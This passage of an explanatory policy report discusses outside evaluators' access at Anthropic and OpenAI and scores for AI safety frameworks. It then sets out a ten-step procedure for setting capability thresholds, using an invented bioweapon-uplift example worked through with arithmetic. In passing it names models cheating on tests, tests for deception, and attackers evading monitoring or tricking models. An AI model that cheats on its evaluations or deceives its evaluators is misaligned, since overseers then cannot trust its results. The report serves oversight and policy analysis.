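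They couldn't see much of METR's evidence either. Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. He may be right, but the public then has to rely on METR's judgement.

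### What an outsider could check

| Decision | What settled it | What an outsider could check | What required inside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | A rule for unclear results | The published scores and whether Anthropic followed its rule | The participants' plans and how graders marked them |
| OpenAI's "High" ratings, 2025 and 2026 | Precaution | Whether the safeguards on sale resist attack | How likely OpenAI thought it was that each product met the definition |
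| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Tests and expert-led attacks | The two unknown flaws, once OpenAI reported them to the software's makers | Whether the unrestricted model can break into many other systems |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Tests of behaviour | Very little, because the model wasn't released | The tests and the failure rate |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Expert judgement | The wording of the threshold and the published summaries | The experts' full exchanges with the model |
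| Anthropic's AI research, November 2026 | A forecast | Trends in public models' scores | Results and forecasts for unreleased models |

As with test scores, findings that a model had crossed a threshold were easier to check than findings that it hadn't. The browser's makers can confirm that Astra found a real flaw, but a summary isn't enough for anyone to confirm that Mythos 5.1 would fail to replace a rare specialist. Wrongly concluding that it would fail would be the more dangerous error.

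### What the frameworks commit companies to

An outsider can check a decision against a company's framework only if the framework is specific. In the assessment described earlier, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its score doesn't apply to the current version.

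The scores were especially low where a company would have to limit its own discretion, for example by defining its risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards determines how much risk remains. But outsiders can't see what that tolerance is or notice when it changes. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

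There is a reasonable case for flexibility. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical while AI risk management is young and so much is technically uncertain. A rule fixed too early can also target the wrong thing, as when the Delaney clause led the FDA to propose a ban on saccharin. Anthropic also cites competition. Its policy separates its plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone.

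These arguments are stronger for some commitments than others. Uncertainty about how to test a model is a good reason not to fix the test for years, but a company can still state how much harm it would accept and revise that later with an explanation. Its framework can also name the person with the final say. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, three times the median, so at least some of the missing commitments were feasible.

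Companies can also make their revisions easier to follow. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. Anthropic now keeps a public archive of past safety goals. For example, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal from February 2026 to build an internal system that could defeat the company's weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for trying. The deadline was January 2027, and Anthropic declared the goal complete in October. Readers can compare the result with the original wording, but Anthropic itself compared the system with the outsiders.

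### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without approval, and Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's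 permission to publish. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

The agreements that OpenAI announced with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November have narrower terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and can redact confidential material. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full report. Transluce says this isn't "employee-level" access.

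Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms on conversations with OpenAI employees. Apollo can publish what it learns from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She values these conversations because employees can point out what evaluators have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups.

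These limits matter most for decisions based on expert judgement. An evaluator could repeat the Astra tests with access to only the model. To assess a close decision, such as the one on CB-2, the evaluator would also want to know which employees disagreed and why. A court may be able to get that information without the company's consent. California sued OpenAI in the same week as the announcement, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

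In early December, the pilots were too new to show whether embedded evaluators change decisions. Under the published terms, an evaluator who thinks a company has misjudged a threshold can publish that opinion, subject to redactions. At OpenAI, Transluce can also take a dispute to the board's committee. Evaluators can't stop a release. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that on 30 November, Amodei called for a law that would require embedded evaluators and let regulators block both releases and internal training. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The delay was voluntary, and Anthropic set both its length and the standard for ending it.

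## Setting a threshold with several methods, step by step

A combined procedure would divide decisions like Anthropic's delay among officials, outside experts, evaluators and the company. They would make most of these decisions before anyone has a test score to defend. The table lists the ten steps in order, with the method that suits each.

| Step | Method | Output | Sign that it has gone wrong |
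|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the decision and who owns it | Political choice | A written question and a named owner | People disagree after the test about what it was meant to decide |
| 2. Set the tolerable risk | Political choice, checked by comparison | A harm, a yearly likelihood and a scope | The limit is a word such as "severe" |
| 3. Model the path to harm | Expert judgement and past incidents | Estimates for each part of the path, with ranges | One unpublished guess drives the result |
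| 4. Derive the capability threshold | Calculation, then expert judgement | A level that evaluators can test | Evaluators can't tell whether a model has reached it |
| 5. Agree the tests | Consensus among evaluators | A fixed protocol | Nearly every model passes, or nearly every model fails |
| 6. Fix the rule for unclear results | Political choice | A written default | Someone proposes the rule after seeing the scores |
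| 7. Test | Empirical evidence | An estimate with its margin of error | The model cheats, or evaluators stop trying early |
| 8. Review the safeguards | Attack tests, then expert judgement | A cautious estimate of how much they help | The people who built them also grade them |
| 9. Decide and give reasons | A named executive's choice, within the limit | A signed, public decision | The reasons answer a question that nobody put to the experts |
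| 10. Set a date and triggers for revision | Political choice, informed by monitoring | An expiry date, a list of triggers and a default | The limit changes just as a model is about to exceed it |

The first six steps don't require a finished model. In the example below, a developer is training a model that gives good laboratory advice, and officials worry that it could help someone carry out a biological attack. All the figures are invented except the measured uplift of 1.4, which comes from the laboratory trial with 153 novices.

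### Stating the decision and setting the limit

The public body first writes down the question: may the developer offer this model to the general public for the next 12 months, and with what safeguards? Writing it down makes it harder for anyone to switch to an easier question after an unwelcome answer, as the FDA did with aducanumab. The public body is responsible for the limit on risk, and a named executive at the developer makes the release decision within that limit.

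The public body then decides that the model may add at most 0.001 to the yearly probability of an attack that kills 100 people or more. This is a political choice, but officials can check it by comparing it with limits on other hazards. It is 100 times looser than the British nuclear limit for accidents of that size at a single site, and officials should be able to explain why.

Koessler and colleagues argue that officials should count a technology's benefits when they define the limit. If officials expect the model to speed up medical research, they can allow more risk. The developer shouldn't then cite the same benefit to excuse a model that exceeds the limit.

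The limit must also specify which kinds of harm it covers and over what period. A limit that covers fewer kinds of harm should be stricter, because each kind is only part of the total. US rocket regulators, for example, once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three launch hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A 12-month period suits a company's planning, but Koessler and colleagues point out that it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The public body in the example therefore counts any attack that the model helps to prepare during the year, even if the attack comes later.

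A single probability limit for "100 people or more" treats an attack that kills 100 the same as one that kills a million. The Dutch nuclear regulator avoids this by cutting the acceptable probability a hundredfold whenever the death toll rises tenfold. Under this rule, a public body that allowed a probability of 1 in 1,000 for 100 deaths would allow only 1 in 10 million for 10,000 deaths.

Companies often skip this step. Stelling and colleagues recommend that they at least describe scenarios and attach probabilities to them.

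### From attempted attacks to a capability threshold

Experts now model the path to harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes six stages: define the scenarios, build a model of each, estimate the risk without AI, choose test scores that track the danger, estimate the uplift, and add up the results. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply these stages to biology. They could describe how an attack would unfold, but they concluded that there was too little evidence to support a numerical limit, and they gave no figure for how often people would attempt an attack. Real officials would also lack this evidence, so the example has to use invented inputs.

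In the example, experts estimate that people would make 20 attempts a year without the model and that each has a 0.01% chance of success. They combine their answers by a rule they chose beforehand. The yearly probability of a successful attack is then about 20 × 0.0001 = 0.002. If the model makes each attempt k times as likely to succeed, and safeguards remove a share s of that uplift, then

added risk = 20 × 0.0001 × (k − 1) × (1 − s).

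Without safeguards, s is zero and the added risk reaches the limit of 0.001 when k − 1 = 0.5, so the capability threshold is an uplift of 1.5. If safeguards remove 80% of the uplift, k − 1 can be five times as large, and the threshold rises to 3.5.

The number of attempts is the weakest input, so the experts repeat the calculation with other values.

| Attempts a year | Threshold without safeguards | Threshold if safeguards remove 80% of the uplift |
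|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

A developer that prefers a lenient threshold can get one by arguing for five attempts, and few outsiders could prove it wrong. If officials considered 5, 20 and 100 attempts equally likely, the average would be about 42 and the threshold without safeguards would be about 1.24. The experts should publish the whole table to show how much the threshold depends on the number of attempts, which nobody has observed.

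Evaluators can't measure how much a model helps real attackers, so experts have to translate the threshold into something testable, such as success at harmless laboratory tasks. In 2024, the AI company Magic set a numerical threshold for hacking. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, one of Magic's criteria is that the model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws at least tenfold. Evaluators could in principle check that, but the criterion doesn't show how much risk a tenfold cut would add.

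Vague wording makes this step fail. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its lower weapons threshold. It also conceded that many models already gave "significant help" on a literal reading of its higher threshold. Anthropic said this reading didn't match the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the text.

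### Agreeing the tests and the rule for doubt

Evaluators can choose the tests by consensus, since the limit is no longer being negotiated. Anterola and colleagues accept a test only if current models don't already score near the top, independent groups have repeated it, and it bears directly on the harm. They rejected one popular set of hacking tasks because models already solved about 93% of them.

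The protocol must also set the computing budget and the software around the model in advance. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved models' performance on practice attacks by up to 59%, so a developer that can choose the budget after a trial run can influence the result. Jackson and colleagues recommend assessing the whole system, including its tools and interface, because that is what people will use.

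Then the public body decides what to do if the results are unclear. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, shows how much this decision can matter. The researchers had 527 people with little specialist training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased model, some used only the internet, and others used the internet on the first day and the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

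Gupta and colleagues fixed their main test in advance. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant, equal at least 10% of the grading scale, and appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one. Only the improvement in radiological plans met all these conditions. In the chemical study, the model's help with the practical side of revised plans came close to the limit but did not count as material uplift.

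Their rule guards well against false alarms. It also corrects for making many comparisons by requiring stronger evidence on each one. If a study compared 20 measures, for example, the usual 5% standard would shrink to 0.25% for each. This correction is good practice when a false discovery is the main worry, but it increases the chance of missing a real danger.

A public body could choose the opposite default and treat the model as over the threshold unless the evidence shows it is below. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4. Levy and Perl apply the same burden of proof to accidental failures, so a system passes only if its highest plausible failure rate is within the limit.

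The default also affects how carefully a developer tests. If evaluators must prove that a model has crossed the threshold, the developer benefits from a small, noisy study that can't prove anything. If the developer must prove that the model is below the threshold, it has a reason to pay for a larger study.

### What an uplift of 1.4 settles

Suppose the developer tests the model and measures an uplift of 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, the same figures Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task. The best estimate is just below the threshold of 1.5, but the interval extends well above and below it. If the uncertainty is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true uplift is above 1.5.

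| Rule for unclear results | No safeguards (threshold 1.5) | Safeguards remove 80% (threshold 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Go by the best estimate | Release | Release |
| Treat as crossed only if the whole interval is above the threshold | Release | Release |
| Treat as crossed unless the whole interval is below the threshold | Don't release to the public | Release |
| Wait until the interval is entirely on one side | Wait | Release |

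Waiting could take a very long time because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants. If the estimate stayed at 1.4, the trial would need about 80 times as many people, or more than 12,000, to bring the top of the interval below 1.5. A public body that chooses to wait should set a date when another rule takes over.

For a possible epidemic, the precautionary rule in the third row is the most defensible. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse, and a delayed release is much easier to reverse than an epidemic. The table also shows that good safeguards can make the rules agree, because every rule permits release at a threshold of 3.5.

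Even a precise result of 1.4 wouldn't settle the matter, because it measures success at a task and the threshold concerns success at a whole attack. Suppose an attack has three stages: planning, which succeeds half the time, production, which succeeds 1% of the time, and delivery, which succeeds 2% of the time. The chance that all three succeed is

0.5 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0001,

which matches the experts' 0.01%. If the model multiplies success by 1.4 in production alone, the attack is 1.4 times as likely to succeed. If it does so at every stage, the figure is 1.4³ ≈ 2.7, far above the threshold. A model that helps only with planning can't do more than double the attacker's chances, however brilliant its advice, because planning already works half the time.

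The laboratory trial doesn't show which of these cases is closest. Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift of 1.32 for completing the three central tasks, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, so the benefits didn't obviously multiply from task to task. But only nine people completed all three, and none of the tasks involved planning or delivering an attack.

Some stages also offer more than one route. An attacker who can't make a material might be able to obtain it elsewhere, as Anterola and colleagues point out, so a model that includes only one route will underestimate the attacker's chance of success. Two independent routes that each work 1% of the time give the attacker a chance of about 2%.

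The formula also assumes that the model doesn't encourage more people to try. If attempts doubled to 40 and each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the added risk would be

(40 × 1.4 − 20) × 0.0001 = 0.0036,

more than three times the limit. A laboratory trial can't detect this effect, because the researchers recruit the participants. The experts have to estimate it separately and, if it seems likely, lower the threshold.

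### Reviewing safeguards and giving reasons

The result now depends on whether the safeguards remove 80% of the uplift. For hacking, Anterola and colleagues list what auditors would need to know, and most of it also applies to biology: how many people get past identity checks with false details, how often attackers evade monitoring or trick the model, how many accounts they take over, and how well the developer protects the model's weights.

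The developer can work out beforehand how good the safeguards have to be. To keep the added risk within the limit even at the top of the interval, an uplift of 2.62, they must remove

1 − 0.5 ÷ 1.62 ≈ 69%.

Reviewers who think 80% is optimistic but are confident of 70% can therefore approve the release. With 100 attempts a year, the safeguards would have to remove about 94%, and few reviewers could vouch for that.

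If the developer adds safeguards, evaluators should repeat the original test with the same pass mark. Gupta and colleagues report that after the radiological result, the developer changed their model's training and content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the limits on the same test. Outside reviewers should still try to break the new safeguards, since a developer that knows the test can tune the model to pass it.

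In the example, reviewers accept the 80% figure and the executive approves a public release with safeguards. The published decision lists the added risk as 0.00016 a year on the best estimate and 0.00065 at the top of the interval, both within the limit of 0.001. It also lists any dissent among the experts and the assumption most likely to be wrong, the number of attempts. As in EPA's two-step rule for benzene, the developer can consider cost when deciding how far below the limit to go, but can't use cost to justify exceeding it.

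By the same arithmetic, the added risk at the top of the interval, with these safeguards, reaches the limit at about 31 attempts a year. The public body should reopen the decision if intelligence agencies come to believe that there are more than 30 attempts a year, if tests suggest that the safeguards remove less than 70% of the uplift, or if someone finds a way to make the model more capable. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after any material update, with the system tested against the same limit as before.

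The approval expires after 12 months, and only vetted customers keep access if the review is late.

### Should the estimate inform the decision or determine it?

The procedure uses a risk estimate to set a capability threshold, then tests the model against that threshold. Koessler and colleagues recommend this order and argue that, for now, risk estimates should inform but not determine decisions about where to set a capability threshold or whether to release a model.

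Their main reason is that the estimates are still unreliable, partly because companies and governments each hold only some of the relevant knowledge. Evaluators can measure capabilities with much less uncertainty. In the example, different reasonable guesses about the number of attempts move the threshold from 1.1 to 3, so a rule that automatically followed the estimate would depend mostly on that guess.

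Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to judge separate parts of an attack, to make it harder for a company to produce a conveniently low estimate.

Even when a risk estimate only informs the decision, a company whose estimate exceeds the limit might have to run further tests with outside evaluators, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. Koessler and colleagues would also let a company keep a capability threshold that looks too lenient given the estimate, if the capability has large benefits or there are good reasons to distrust the estimate. They expect to give risk estimates more weight as the methods improve.

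The weakest part of the proposal is that it lets companies keep a lenient threshold. There are always good reasons to distrust an estimate of AI risk, and a company will find them more persuasive when the estimate is inconvenient.

Supporters of stricter rules want less room for this. Under Levy and Perl's scheme, a system would get a certificate only if it was shown to be within the public limit, and anyone could repeat the test and challenge the result. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* argues that thresholds should be quantitative even when the numbers are uncertain, because otherwise nobody knows when a model is getting close to one. Numbers also help people learn from mistakes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that a forecast that a model will "significantly" increase attacks is hard to prove wrong, while a forecast of 20 attempts a year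 can turn out to be clearly too low.

Strict rules work only if somebody can meet the standard of proof. Levy and Perl's example is an automatic braking system that may fail no more than once in a billion hours, and they use a formula called Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many samples a test needs. For 99% confidence, with a margin of error no larger than one in a billion, the formula gives

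ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples.

No developer could run that many. A regulator that insisted on the standard would have to ban everything or quietly accept something weaker.

However, a rough estimate can sometimes support a firm decision. Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to the most advanced hacking models would add about $68 billion of damage a year. Even if AI-based defences cancelled all the added damage from common attacks such as phishing, about $18 billion would remain, far above their $1 billion reference level. They chose most of the inputs themselves, so the total could be badly wrong, but only a very large error would change their conclusion about public access. Their conclusion about access for vetted customers is much less secure, because plausible changes to the inputs could change it.

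It is probably best to set the threshold flexibly and apply it strictly. Experts and officials can argue about the estimate, depart from it and explain why. Once they have set the threshold and the rule for doubt, both should bind the developer until the next review. The developer could tighten the threshold at any time, but only the public body could loosen it, and never while a decision on a particular model was pending. This would allow for uncertainty without letting a company that wants to release a model interpret it in its own favour.

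### When there is no time for every step

A decision may be urgent if someone finds a new way around the safeguards of a model already on sale. Two days is too little time to assemble a panel of experts and run a trial. Koessler and colleagues regard capability thresholds as the right trigger for fast responses such as pausing, because checking a capability is much faster than estimating a risk.

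The public body and the developer can prepare for this by agreeing which test results or incidents will trigger immediate restrictions on a model, and who gives the order. That person doesn't need to prove that the risk exceeds the limit. OpenAI had no such proof when it paused some work on Astra in August 2026.

The earlier calculation shows how long the remaining steps can take. Suppose the safeguards in the example fail completely and the true uplift is 2.62. The model then adds risk at a rate of 0.00324 a year and uses up the whole year's allowance in

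0.001 ÷ 0.00324 ≈ 0.31 years,

or a little under four months. With 100 attempts a year instead of 20, it would take about three weeks. If the developer can't repair the safeguards and have them reviewed well within that time, it should restrict access first and investigate afterwards.

Developers sometimes face pressure to release a model quickly. During an epidemic, vaccine researchers might need the laboratory model before anyone has finished testing it. The developer should not rush to publish the weights, but it could give a small number of known laboratories supervised access, which would help the people with the most urgent need and expose few others to the risk.

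In either case, the person in charge can postpone the new expert estimates and the larger trial, and rely on the existing threshold and rule for doubt. They should still record the decision and the reasons that day, and set an expiry date a few weeks away. On that date, a restriction should continue until someone completes the postponed steps, while emergency access should end unless someone has completed them. Otherwise a company could avoid the full procedure by declaring one emergency after another.
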